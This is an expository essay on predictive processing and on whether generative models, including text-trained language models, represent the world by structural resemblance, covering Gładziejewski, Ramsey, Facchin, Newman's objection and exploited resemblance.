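# How a generative model confined to its evidence could represent the world by structural resemblance

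## Predictive models that see only their own evidence

Predictive processing is a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind that brains perceive and act by reducing the mismatch between the sensory input they predict and the input they receive. The predictions come from an internal model of what causes the input, and on a common reading of the theory the brain has no other access to its surroundings. Some philosophers, including Paweł Gładziejewski in *Predictive coding and representationalism* (2015), argue that such a model represents the world much as a map represents a town. On their view, relations among parts of the model match relations among things outside, and an animal that relies on the model succeeds because they match. Critics doubt that resemblance can make a model represent the world, and some doubt that the model represents anything at all. The argument also bears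 on large language models, which learn by predicting their input too, and many of which receive only text.

### From sensory effects back to their causes

The theory answers a problem about perception that is a good deal older. In 1867 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz wrote that we only ever perceive the excitation of our nerves, and that we arrive at external objects by an unconscious activity that amounts to inferring a cause from its effect. Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer on the theory, describe the task as an inverse problem. Things in the world cause sensory signals, and the brain has to get from the signals back to the things, although one signal can have many possible causes. They borrow a picture from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of someone locked in the control room of a giant robot who must steer it through a dangerous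 world with only the robot's sensors to go on. (Nobody sits in the control room of a brain, of course. Words like "hypothesis" and "inference" stand here for states and processes of nervous tissue.)

Causes that a system cannot observe and has to infer are its hidden causes. A generative model is a model of how hidden causes produce data. In its usual mathematical form it has two ingredients. The prior, p(c), is the probability of a cause c before the current data come in. The likelihood, p(s | c), is the probability of a signal s if that cause is present. Run forwards, from cause to signal, the model generates mock data, which is where the name comes from. Run backwards, by Bayes' rule, it yields the posterior, the probability of the cause given the signal:

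p(c | s) = p(s | c) × p(c) / p(s)

Gładziejewski illustrates this with a system that must tell a tiger from a plush toy that looks like one. In a version with invented figures, the system starts with a prior of 0.8 for a tiger and 0.2 for a toy. A tiger stays silent for a given minute with probability 0.5, and a toy with probability 0.99. The table shows the result after a minute of silence for this system and for a second one with the priors reversed.

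| Prior for tiger | Tiger and silent | Toy and silent | Silence either way | Posterior for tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | 0.598 | 0.4 / 0.598 ≈ 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 | 0.892 | 0.1 / 0.892 ≈ 0.11 |

Silence is evidence for the toy in both rows, because a toy is almost certain to be silent. But after the same silent minute, a tiger is more probable in the first system and a toy in the second, solely because their priors differ. Each posterior then serves as the prior for the next minute. If the minutes are independent, the first system's probability of a tiger falls from 0.67 to about 0.51 after a second silent minute and to about 0.34 after a third. A single roar in the first minute would have raised it above 0.99.

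### Prediction error, precision and action

Exact Bayesian calculation takes a line of arithmetic with two hypotheses, but is often intractable with indefinitely many. Wiese and Metzinger explain that a system can approximate it by starting with a rough estimate of the hidden cause, predicting the signal it would produce, comparing that prediction with the signal that arrives, and revising the estimate to reduce the difference, or prediction error. Even a poor first guess does little harm if the system repeats these steps enough times.

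How far the estimate should move depends on how reliable the signal is. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures this. Suppose the current estimate puts the tiger 10 metres away and the eyes deliver a reading of 20 metres. If both uncertainties have the familiar bell shape, the best new estimate is

old estimate + [signal precision / (signal precision + prior precision)] × (reading − old estimate)

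In good light, the reading and the old estimate each have a variance of 4, so the fraction is one half and the estimate moves to 15 metres. In fog, the reading has a variance of 36, so the fraction falls to one tenth and the estimate moves only to 11 metres. The raw mismatch is 10 metres in both cases. In this theory, "prediction error" generally means the weighted mismatch, and many of the theory's proponents hold that attention is the adjustment of the weights.

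A realistic model also needs many levels, because causes operate on different scales of space and time. Facchin's critique of Gładziejewski's position, *Are generative models structural representations?*, sets out the standard scheme. Each level predicts the activity of the level beneath it and treats that level as its source of data. Predictions travel down, and only the errors, the part of the signal that the level above failed to predict, travel up. Each level adjusts its predictions until the error across the whole hierarchy is as small as possible. Low levels handle features such as edges and hues, while much higher levels handle expectations such as spring following winter.

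So far the system has reduced error by changing its estimates, which is called perceptual inference. It can also keep its prediction and change the input, which is called active inference. Some authors, especially those close to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, use "active inference" for both processes together. In Gładziejewski's example, a person who settles on the tiger hypothesis also has a standing expectation of not being near large predators. The two conflict, and running away removes the conflict by making the expectation true. On this account, the motor system starts the running by predicting the bodily sensations it would bring, and reflexes move the muscles until those sensations arrive.

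The example also shows why an organism would have such machinery. In the more ambitious versions of the theory, the model includes priors about the organism's own condition, so hunger or injury produces large errors, and reducing error over the long run keeps the animal alive. An accurate view of the surroundings is then a means to survival.

### The evidentiary boundary

In all of this, the system compares one signal with another. The brain has its predicted input and its actual input, and it can reduce the gap between them. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy points out in *The self-evidencing brain* that ideally the brain would compare its own estimate with the true state of affairs. Nothing has the access this would require.

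Hohwy illustrates the consequence with a footprint in the snow. You see the print outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been about, because a burglar would best explain it. If someone asks for evidence of a burglar, you point to the print. The hypothesis explains the evidence and the evidence supports the hypothesis, a pattern that the philosopher of science Carl Hempel called self-evidencing. This reasoning is respectable. But if a neighbour suggests that hoaxers planted the print, then however well a burglar would explain it, you need independent evidence, such as a broken lock. A brain can often check a single signal independently, by comparing sight with touch, but it cannot check all its input at once this way, because any further evidence would be more input.

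This circle draws an evidentiary boundary, with hypotheses and sensory evidence on one side and the hidden causes, which the system can only infer, on the other. Hohwy calls a mind behind such a boundary secluded, and he accepts that seclusion raises the old sceptical worry that a deceiver might be producing all our experience. In his view, though, the brain is not sealed off, because the world still causes its input and prediction error works as feedback from the world on its guesses.

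The tiger figures show that a model's score depends on how well it predicts its input and includes no term for what is really there. The numbers 0.598 and 0.892 in the table are the probabilities that the two models gave to the silence before it occurred. Statisticians call such a probability the evidence for a model. After one silent minute, the model that favours toys is ahead, and it would be ahead even if a tiger were crouching in the grass. A roar would reverse the order (0.402 against 0.108), but only because a roar is new input. Over time, evidence accumulates for a model whose prediction error stays low.

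Philosophers disagree about where the boundary runs. Hohwy places the brain and the sensory organs inside it and the rest of the body outside, arguing that limbs and objects interact to produce sensory input and so are among the things the brain has to model. He adds that the theory doesn't require neurons, and that in principle any system with the right organisation could have such a boundary. Wiese and Metzinger list seclusion as a controversial feature of predictive processing, outside the core that they take to define it. Andy Clark, in *Busting out*, rejects the step from predictive brains to minds confined to the skull, and holds that such brains can take part in larger cognitive circuits. Fabry, in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, likewise denies that predictive processing rules out accounts of cognition that give the body and the environment a larger role. These objections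 concern how much belongs to the mind, and probably do less to resolve the difficulty about representation, since a circuit made of a brain and a notebook still gets its information about tigers through whatever input reaches it.

If a system never compares its model with the world, what makes the model about the world? A variable that becomes active in the presence of tigers could stand for tigers, or for a pattern in the input, such as stripes, teeth and roars that tend to occur together. Both interpretations fit the same predictions and errors. Saying that tigers caused the input doesn't settle which is right, because the light reflected from their fur and the activity of the retina also caused it, and both are closer to the model in the causal chain. A model might have to resemble the hidden causes to keep predicting well, but that claim needs a separate argument.

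### Vehicle, target and content

The terms vehicle, target and content, from the philosophy of representation, make the puzzle easier to handle. The vehicle is the concrete thing that does the representing, which for a printed street map is paper and ink. The target is what the map is about, the town. The content is how the map presents the town as being, for instance with a footbridge north of the station. If the council pulls down the footbridge, the content becomes inaccurate, but the ink is unchanged and the map is still about that town. A photograph of the map on a phone has the same content in a different vehicle.

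Anyone who says that the brain represents the world with a generative model needs a vehicle for that representation, presumably some arrangement of neural connections and activity, and a theorist's equation is not enough. This matters because Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, describes the brain as looking "as if" it makes sense of its input under a generative model, and says that this mathematical equivalence allows more than one interpretation. Anyone who says that the model concerns only its own input is making a claim about the target. The first system in the tiger example may well represent one thing as four times as common as another, but the two sides disagree about whether those things are tigers and toys or two sorts of sensory pattern.

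Dolega, in *Moderate Predictive Processing*, credits the philosopher William Ramsey with separating two questions about representation. The first is what makes a structure function as a representation. A street map used to line a drawer still has all its ink, but nobody is using it to stand in for the town. The second is what gives a representation its particular content, so that a map is of Siena and not of another town with a similar layout. Answering either question can leave the other open. Gładziejewski's proposal mainly addresses function. It holds that the model counts as a representation because it structurally resembles its target, guides action, works in the target's absence and lets the system detect its own errors. Dolega thinks the disagreement over how far predictive processing is a representational theory ultimately comes down to content, and that the framework itself does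 too little to determine what the content is. If that is right, a convincing account of what the model does for an animal would still not establish whether the model is about tigers.

### Models whose only evidence is text

A text-trained model raises the same puzzle more sharply. Such a model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "the tiger began to roar" and the model gave "roar" a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.2; at 0.6 it would be about 0.5. The procedure then makes small changes to the strengths of the network's connections to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous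 number of times. To write, the trained model produces a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A brain behind an evidentiary boundary at least receives light and sound from the tiger, and its owner can walk round the animal for a better look. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls many language models text-bound, because their inputs, outputs and training data consist solely of text, apart from signals of human approval. Some newer systems also take in images, so they contrast less starkly with brains. Text is also a loose trace of the world, since people write about tigers that are absent, long dead or made up. Someone who suspects that a predictive model is only about its input could say that the model's internal states stand for the patterns in which people use the word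 "tiger".

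## What a structure must do to count as a representation

Unless a model's internal states stand for something, it makes no sense to ask whether they stand for tigers or for patterns in the input. Theorists of the predictive brain usually assume such states do stand for something. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that cognitive scientists use the word "representation" far too freely, and defenders of structural representation have since tried to meet the standard he set.

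### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge requires anyone who posits a representation in a theory of the mind to show what it does inside the system that amounts to representing, as opposed to filtering or triggering something. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When asked how, she describes the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that regulate them. Her answer explains the filtering well but gives no reason to call any of it representation.

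Ramsey starts from the everyday notion of a representation. As Morgan reports, he holds that a representation is about something, that it can misrepresent that thing, and that what it is about affects what it causes. For example, you say hello if you take the person at the door for a friend, but not if you take her for an enemy. Maps and sentences have these features because a human reader interprets them. A brain has no inner reader, and positing one would only raise the question of how that reader's own representations work. So a theory has to explain through ordinary mechanisms how something in a brain can have these features.

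Given Ramsey's distinction between function and content, a theory of content doesn't by itself show that a structure counts as a representation. Ruth Millikan, who explains content by biological function, holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to ready the body for them. Morgan, following Ramsey, sees no more reason to say that adrenaline represents something than to say that filtering blood does.

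Ramsey often starts with something that everyone would call a representation, works out what it does for its users, and asks whether a scientist's posit does something similar enough. Gładziejewski calls this the compare-to-prototype strategy. He treats a good match as only one way to qualify as a representation, so the strategy doesn't have to tie science to common sense, and it leaves room for representations that look like nothing familiar. A posit can also fail the comparison. If some neural structure worked just like a battery, calling it a representation of the time left before it runs down would add nothing, and might lead researchers to look for a code instead of a store of energy.

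The receptor is the best-known example of a structure that fails to count as a representation. A fuel gauge is uncontroversially a representation, and its needle covaries with the fuel level. Certain cells in a frog's visual system, which neuroscientists call bug detectors, also covary with the presence of bugs. But a driver who reads the gauge learns that the tank is nearly empty, and may then look for a petrol station, ring home or decide to risk it. When the frog's cells fire, its tongue snaps at the spot where the bug is. Ramsey concludes that the gauge informs someone, whereas the cells are only a link in the causal chain from bug to tongue and so are not really representations.

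Even if the cells carry information about bugs and evolved because they do, that isn't enough to make them representations. *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (Facchin, 2021) shows why. On a standard definition, a state V indicates a condition T if finding V makes T more probable, that is, if P(T | V) > P(T). Finding a gun's firing pin against the cartridge makes it more probable that someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths fit pins because of this connection. But few people would say that a gun represents the state of its trigger. If indicating something and having the function of doing so were sufficient for representation, almost any device with a part that responds reliably to something else would contain representations, a result philosophers call panrepresentationalism.

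On Morgan's account, Ramsey does count internal models as representations when they share the abstract structure of some outside system and an agent manipulates them to reason about that system or deal with it. The model then stands in for the system. Ramsey found such models mainly in older theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols. He thought that the neural-network theories replacing them posit mostly receptors, and that cognitive science was therefore moving back towards behaviourism while keeping its talk of representations. Predictive processing is usually a neural-network theory too, so if its generative models qualify as representations in this sense, his conclusion was at least too sweeping.

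### The argument from maps

Gładziejewski takes the cartographic map as his prototype. His argument has two premises:

1. A structure that has the four features through which a map serves its user does the job of a representation.
2. The generative models of predictive processing have these four features.

Generative models therefore function as representations. The table shows the four features in a street map and in a generative model as he describes it.

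| Feature | Street map | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural resemblance | Distances and directions on paper match those in the town | Probabilities and dependencies in the model match those among causes in the world |
| Guiding action | A walker chooses turnings by it | The organism acts on estimates that the model yields |
| Working without the target | A tourist plans a route at home | The model predicts what hasn't happened yet, and perhaps runs freely in dreams and imagination |
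| Detecting errors | A walker with a bad map keeps getting lost | Action that relies on a bad model brings large prediction errors |

Resemblance is on the list because the map's usefulness depends on it. The walker's success depends on the match between plan and town, and an outdated plan will usually lead her astray. The plan might also match the weave of a carpet somewhere, but no one's journey depends on that. The match with the town need not be complete, since a plan that showed every paving stone would be useless. Gładziejewski thinks that a generative model reproduces how likely different causes are, what sensory effects they tend to have and how they influence one another, rather than the layout of its surroundings.

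He requires all four features together to exclude structures that have only some of them and plainly aren't representations. A key opens a lock because its shape matches the lock's, but no one would say that the key represents the lock, a point he takes from the psychologist François Tonneau. Guiding action in the target's absence isn't sufficient either, since some structures control behaviour off-line even though nobody has a good reason to call them representations.

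This strategy is weak because conditions that block the known counterexamples may still let in an unknown one. Gładziejewski claims immunity from counterexamples only until someone proves otherwise. Facchin adds that error detection seems to be included only because it makes counterexamples harder to find. If error detection is part of what makes something a representation, someone should be able to explain why.

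### Do receptors have the same features?

The first premise faces a problem if something that clearly doesn't represent anything has all four features. Morgan argues that structural representations and receptors are the same thing, and that anything that meets the conditions for one meets the conditions for the other. He thinks they seem different only because people are thinking of the rich models used in remembering or imagining, and tacitly assume that all structural representations have the same abilities. On his view, structural representations might be genuine representations, but even plants have them, so having them can't be what makes something a mind.

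The test case is the thermostat, which often contains a bimetallic strip, two bonded metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip changes shape as the room warms. Facchin points out that each state of the strip corresponds to one temperature, and that longer states correspond to higher temperatures. This is a structural resemblance in the same sense as the map's. A similar mapping exists for the hair in a hygrometer, the float in a fuel tank and, he thinks, any receptor.

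Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, accept that the mapping exists but argue that the thermostat doesn't use it. Suppose someone alters the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The order of the shapes no longer matches the order of the temperatures, but the thermostat still works as long as the strip takes this shape when the room is at 33 °C and the shape puts the furnace into the right state for that temperature. By contrast, if a map shows a station on the wrong side of the river, people who rely on the map to find the station will go to the wrong place.

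This argument works for some thermostats, but perhaps not for the usual kind. In a simple heating thermostat, the strip bends away from an electrical contact as the room warms, and the circuit breaks at the set temperature, say 20 °C. The furnace then stays off at 25 °C and at 33 °C because a warmer room bends the strip further. If the strip at 33 °C went back to roughly its shape at 17 °C, the circuit would close and the furnace would heat a room that was already too hot. To keep the altered thermostat working, an engineer would have to change the switch too, and give each shape its own connection to the furnace. The device would then amount to a lookup table, in which the order of the entries makes no difference. In the ordinary thermostat, the order of the strip's shapes matters. It also allows the dial to work, since moving the contact further along the strip's path raises the temperature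 at which the furnace cuts out.

So the ordinary thermostat, supposedly a clear case of a mere detector, exploits a resemblance. But that resemblance consists only of a single ordering along a line. A street map, by contrast, has distances and directions between hundreds of places, which a reader can use to work out routes that no one has listed.

Facchin has a further argument that would apply even to the lookup table. If the room passes through three temperatures and the strip passes through the corresponding states in a different order, the strip will at some moment be in the wrong state and the furnace will do the wrong thing. Every receptor therefore depends on a resemblance between the order of its own states in time and the order of events outside. Facchin applies this to an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, and the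 pitch of the calls happens to rise with the height of the predators. Shea says that the monkeys ignore this pattern and just respond to each call. Facchin replies that monkeys will die if the calls don't come in the same order as the predators.

That is true, but it seems to mean only that each response has to be correct when it occurs. The switch in the lookup thermostat responds to the strip's present shape and keeps no record of earlier ones. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski could scramble the order of the shapes and leave every response correct. Nobody can do this with the order in time, because a state that occurs at the wrong time is already an incorrect response. Facchin objects that ruling out resemblance in time would be arbitrary, since neural networks may resemble their targets through the way their activity unfolds. A defender can allow such resemblance but require that something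 in the system respond to the relation between successive states, as a device that measured how fast the room was warming would. If the order counts as exploited merely because the system malfunctions when it breaks, then Facchin is right, but almost by definition.

### Who or what is in control

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish receptors from structural representations by what drives them. They compare two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows a satellite navigation system, so her choices depend on the device's internal workings as well as on the streets. Receptors resemble the first walker's strategy, because their targets, or something correlated with those targets, drive them. A structural representation changes partly according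 to its own internal organization and can represent events before they happen. On their account, predictive processing combines the two, with the senses as its receptors.

The bimetallic strip is a receptor by this test, no matter how much the furnace depends on its shape. The strip bends only in response to the room's actual temperature, so it can't simulate what would happen if someone opened a window.

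Facchin answers that some receptors are just as independent of their targets. One of his examples is a robot that had to follow a moving target by sight, using an artificially evolved neural network. One unit in the network, a touch receptor, fed its own noisy output back to itself. With no target in view, this noise built up until it set the robot spinning, which brought the target back into view. So a receptor started a behaviour directed at a target the robot had no contact with. But the noise didn't resemble the target or its path. The example shows how easily a system can act without contact with its target. Gładziejewski had already conceded this when he asked for more than off-line control.

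Another robot comes closer to having all four features. The engineer Simon Bovet gave it a small network for each of its senses and for its movements. Each network compared the current state of, say, vision with the state expected from everything else the robot was sensing and doing, and the mismatch drove the motors. In a T-shaped maze, the robot learned to turn towards the side where it had felt a touch cue, and so to reach a reward that it could not sense at the start. Facchin holds that the network consists only of receptors. But a robot that learns what to expect and moves in response to its errors is close to a miniature predictive-processing system, and a defender might gladly say that it represents its maze. Facchin foresees this answer and turns to a device that he expects nobody to accept as representing anything.

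Facchin describes a smoke detector on a ceiling. Ordinary smoke rises into it and closes a switch, which rings an alarm. In this building, fires also produce heavy toxic fumes that stay near the floor, where the detector can't sense them, and linger after the fire is out. So an engineer puts a capacitor, a component that stores charge, between the switch and the alarm. It charges while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing for a time. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes, although the two never interact. If the charge runs down too early, the alarm stops while the air is still poisonous. Facchin concludes that the capacitor resembles its target, guides the alarm and works without contact with the fumes. For error detection, he adds a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms that there was a fire. The capacitor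 then meets all four conditions, although it still only powers the alarm.

The capacitor is a harder case than the strip. The dispersing fumes don't lower its charge, so nothing guarantees that the two will stay in step. The engineer has to choose a capacitor that takes about as long to discharge as the building takes to ventilate, and if someone installs stronger fans, the old capacitor will discharge too slowly. The device therefore depends on a resemblance in time. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski themselves describe an imaginary system that has no senses and copes only because an internal process keeps in step with its surroundings, and they count that process as a structural representation. Once the fire is out, the capacitor is a crude version of such a process. They could accept it as a minimal representation or look for a fifth condition that excludes it, although Facchin sees no obvious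 candidate.

Adding the timer creates a separate difficulty, because it changes nothing about how the capacitor works. If the capacitor wasn't a representation before, it is hard to see why it should become one now. Its job is also the same as before, which is to keep the alarm ringing. This makes it different from a street map that lined a drawer until someone used it to find their way, an example a defender could give of surroundings changing a thing's job. The timer case seems merely to confirm Facchin's complaint that error detection needs its own justification.

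### If the difference is one of degree

The strip, the capacitor and the map suggest a scale with no obvious gap. Facchin cites the philosophers Nirshberg and Shapiro, who hold that structural representations and indicators differ in degree, not in kind, and that either both count as representations or neither does. Facchin assumes that receptors fail Ramsey's challenge and infers that structural representations, as Gładziejewski defines them, fail as well. Someone more confident that maps in the head are representations can instead conclude that some receptors pass.

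Facchin's conclusion therefore depends on the case against receptors, which not everyone accepts. Robert Rupert counts receptors as representations when they contribute to intelligent behaviour within a system that processes information in distinctively cognitive ways. This condition would exclude firing pins, though Facchin fairly objects that Rupert never makes clear which ways of processing are distinctively cognitive. Miłkowski, Gładziejewski's co-author, argues in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda* ("Madness rather than method") that Gładziejewski should not treat structural representations as the only genuine ones, that Ramsey's classification misled him, and that a more pluralist account would be better.

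The word "representation" would still mean something if representation were a matter of degree. An engineer can explain the thermostat completely by describing the metal, the contact and the furnace, without using the word. But when an animal takes a shortcut it has never used before, a description of its neurons might explain why it turned left, but not why turning left got it to the food. That also depends on how the relations inside the animal match the layout of the ground. The more relations a system uses in this way, and the less its current input dictates how it uses them, the more an explanation would miss by ignoring the match.

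But Gładziejewski's conclusion becomes weaker. Calling a generative model a representation would no longer distinguish it from a thermostat, and anyone claiming that predictive brains are thoroughly representational would need to say how much they represent and in what respects. That depends on how many relations the model shares with the world and how many of those its processing uses. Determining either number requires a definition of resemblance strict enough to exclude accidental matches.

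## Structural resemblance defined, and why it comes cheap

Gładziejewski takes his definition of resemblance from the philosophers O'Brien and Opie's chapter *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004). The definition is precise, but on its own it excludes almost no accidental matches.

### Matching relations instead of sharing properties

A paint chip that is the same green as a wall resembles it in the simplest way, by sharing a property. This first-order resemblance is little help in explaining minds, since a brain that represents a tiger has no stripes. O'Brien and Opie rely on second-order resemblance, in which two systems share a pattern of relations but need not share any properties.

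Let V be a set of objects and ℜV a set of relations among them, and let O and ℜO be a second such pair. The first system resembles the second if we can choose some or all of the objects in V and of the relations in ℜV, pair each chosen object v with an object f(v) of its own in O, and pair each chosen relation r with a relation g(r) of its own in ℜO, so that

if r(v1, ..., vn), then g(r)(f(v1), ..., f(vn))

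In words, whenever one of the chosen relations holds among some of the chosen objects, its partner holds among their partners.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie along a road in that order, with A 3 km from B and B 5 km from C, so that A is 8 km from C. A device has three internal states with the values 2, 5 and 10. Let r be the relation "these two values differ by less than those two" and g(r) the relation "these two towns are closer together than those two". There are six ways to pair the states with the towns.

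| Values for A, B, C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap A–C | Same order as 3, 5, 8 km? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| 2, 10, 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 5, 2, 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | No |
| 5, 10, 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | No |
| 10, 2, 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 10, 5, 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | No |

Only the first assignment preserves the order of the distances. So once the two relations are fixed, the claim that a given assignment matches could easily have been false.

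Isomorphism and homomorphism are stricter notions that are easy to confuse with this one. An isomorphism pairs every element of one system with exactly one element of the other, with none left over, and the chosen relations hold on one side exactly when they hold on the other. A homomorphism only has to preserve relations in one direction. It may leave elements of the target unused, and it may map two elements to one, as when two dots in a road atlas stand for a town that falls on two pages. But it must map every element of the first system to something in the second. If the road had a fourth town for which the device had no state, the match in the first row would still be a homomorphism but no longer an isomorphism. If the device had a fourth state, a homomorphism would have to map it to a town on the road, whereas O'Brien and Opie's definition allows us to ignore it.

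Other philosophers define the notion differently. Robert Cummins works with isomorphism, so on his account a street plan with one misplaced church strictly represents a slightly different town, and the error is in applying it to the real one. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, stresses that a common structure lets someone reason about the representation and draw conclusions about the thing it represents. Someone who knew only the first row of the table could work out by subtraction that B is closer to A than to C. For Nicholas Shea, as Facchin reports, a structural representation is a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things they stand for. This definition requires more than resemblance, because the match in the first row could hold even if none of the device's states stood for anything.

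### Any relation will do

The table depended on comparing differences between values. In the fifth row, A has 10, B has 2 and C has 5. If a theorist may choose any relation instead, she can declare that the pair 10 and 2 is "tighter" than the pair 2 and 5, and that both are tighter than the pair 10 and 5. Tightness then has the same order as the distances, so the fifth row matches the road. She can do the same for every other row, or for any three objects, such as teaspoons in a drawer.

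The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, published the year before. Russell held that we infer the unperceived causes of our perceptions and can know their structure but nothing else about them. If we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we may assume that the stimuli form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but we can't know what that respect is. Russell's perceiver is in much the same position as a brain behind an evidentiary boundary.

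*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) explains sameness of structure with a crowd of people. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots when the people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the crowd under the relation of acquaintance. We learn something about the crowd from the drawing because we know which relation the lines stand for. But Russell's perceiver knows only that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure, and Newman points out that this is true of any collection with enough members. On Russell's theory, then, we could discover nothing about the unperceived world except how many things it contains.

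Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, trace the argument to a basic fact of set theory. Logicians usually treat a relation as just the set of cases in which it holds. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and any selection from the nine is a two-place relation. Three teaspoons therefore have 2⁹, or 512, such relations among them. For any two-place relation among three towns, at least one of these has the same pattern.

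Newman shows that it doesn't help to exclude relations that are mere lists, as "tighter" was, which he calls fictitious. Suppose four events are named a, α, β and γ, and the desired pattern links a to each of the others but none of those to one another. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this pattern without being a list. The device has relations of this kind too, such as the difference between the remainders when the values are divided by 9. The value 10 then becomes 1, while 2 and 5 stay the same. In the fifth row, the gaps between remainders are 1 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 4 for A and C, which matches the order of the distances. Under this arithmetical relation, the fifth assignment is the only one of the six that works. The state with value 10 therefore goes with C under one relation and with A under the other.

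Calling plain subtraction the important relation here, and remainders a trick, requires some basis for ranking relations. Newman argued that Russell's perceiver has none, because the perceiver knows only which events the relations in the world link. He concluded that Russell would have to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being causally next to something, and give up the doctrine that we know only structure.

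Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Newman's objection to structural accounts. If we know only that some relations or other satisfy a theory, we know only how many objects there are. If we know the structure of particular relations, our knowledge is far from trivial. A claim about differences in value and distances by road concerns particular relations, and it is false under five of the six assignments. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, goes further and argues that the triviality objection dissolves, because a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning until someone specifies which relations must be preserved. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired off without remainder, so they match if only their quantity counts. They do not match if order counts, because there is another fraction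 between any two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3.

This seems right about maps, whose keys and scales show which marks and distances count. Isaac himself finds paintings harder, since it isn't obvious whether the thickness of the paint is part of what matches the scene. A structural account of the mind can avoid triviality by specifying which relations count, but a brain has no key, so anyone giving such an account must also explain why those relations count and others don't.

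Even when the relations are fixed, the same internal structure can match many things by accident. If three friends have birthdays on the 3rd, 6th and 11th of May, the gaps are 3, 5 and 8 days, and the device's states match the birthdays as well as they match the towns. A theory of representation has to solve both this problem and Newman's. Demopoulos and Friedman distinguish this problem from Newman's, which arises even when everyone agrees on the objects in question.

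### Goodman's objections and the appeal to use

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought resemblance was the wrong kind of relation to explain representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains his argument that resemblance is symmetric, so if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first. Representation usually runs one way only. A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph. Resemblance is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself, whereas few things represent themselves. A weaker mapping can avoid the symmetry problem, because there can be a homomorphism from one system to another and none in the other direction. It doesn't avoid the reflexivity problem, because every system still maps perfectly onto itself.

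Even a close resemblance isn't enough for representation. The encyclopedia recounts Hilary Putnam's story of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so Putnam concludes that the trail doesn't represent him.

One answer, from Bartels (2006) in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, is that homomorphism determines only what something could represent, while a separate mechanism, intentional or causal, determines what it actually represents. This blocks Goodman's objections, but for a system that has access to the world only through its input, it leaves the hardest part of the problem to the separate mechanism.

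The more common reply is to count only resemblances that the system uses, an idea Shea has developed into a detailed account of exploited resemblance. Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend some version of it, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's remark that a consensus is emerging around structural accounts of representation in cognitive science. Suppose the device is a delivery robot that subtracts one value from another to decide how long to charge its battery before a trip. Its circuits respond to differences in value, and none divides by nine. The success of its trips depends on the roads, so the birthdays are irrelevant. Goodman's objections also lose their force, because the towns don't use the robot's states, and the robot doesn't use them to navigate its own memory. Facchin, otherwise a critic of structural representation, accepts that exploitable resemblance is neither symmetric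 nor reflexive.

This reply turns a question of definition into one of evidence. The robot's designer knows that it subtracts, but someone studying a brain has to find out how it works. A robot with three charging times stored in a table would make the same trips, so behaviour alone might not reveal the difference, but interfering with the internal states could. If an engineer changes the value for C from 10 to 12, the robot that subtracts will charge for 7 km before going from B to C and for 10 km before going from A to C, while the robot with the table will charge as before. Finding a relation among internal states that fits the world is not such a test, especially if the researcher tried many relations before finding one that fitted.

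We also learn more from the appeal to use about the inside of the system than about the outside. On a level road, distance, travelling time and battery drain rise together, so the robot's values match all three. If the robot has only ever registered the road through its battery meter, someone could argue that its states resemble a pattern in the meter's readings and aren't about towns at all. The fact that the robot subtracts doesn't answer this objection. A defender has to show that the match with distances explains the robot's success better than the match with readings does, and that the better explanation determines what the states are about.

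### Resemblance by degrees

O'Brien and Opie's definition requires only some objects and some relations to match, so two systems can resemble each other to different degrees. In the first row of the table, the gaps match the distances to the kilometre. If the values for A, B and C were 2, 6 and 11, the gaps would be 4, 5 and 9. The order would still be right, but two of the distances would be 1 km too long. With 2, 5 and 7, the gaps would be 3, 2 and 5. B would still lie between the other two, but the robot would treat C as B's nearer neighbour when A is.

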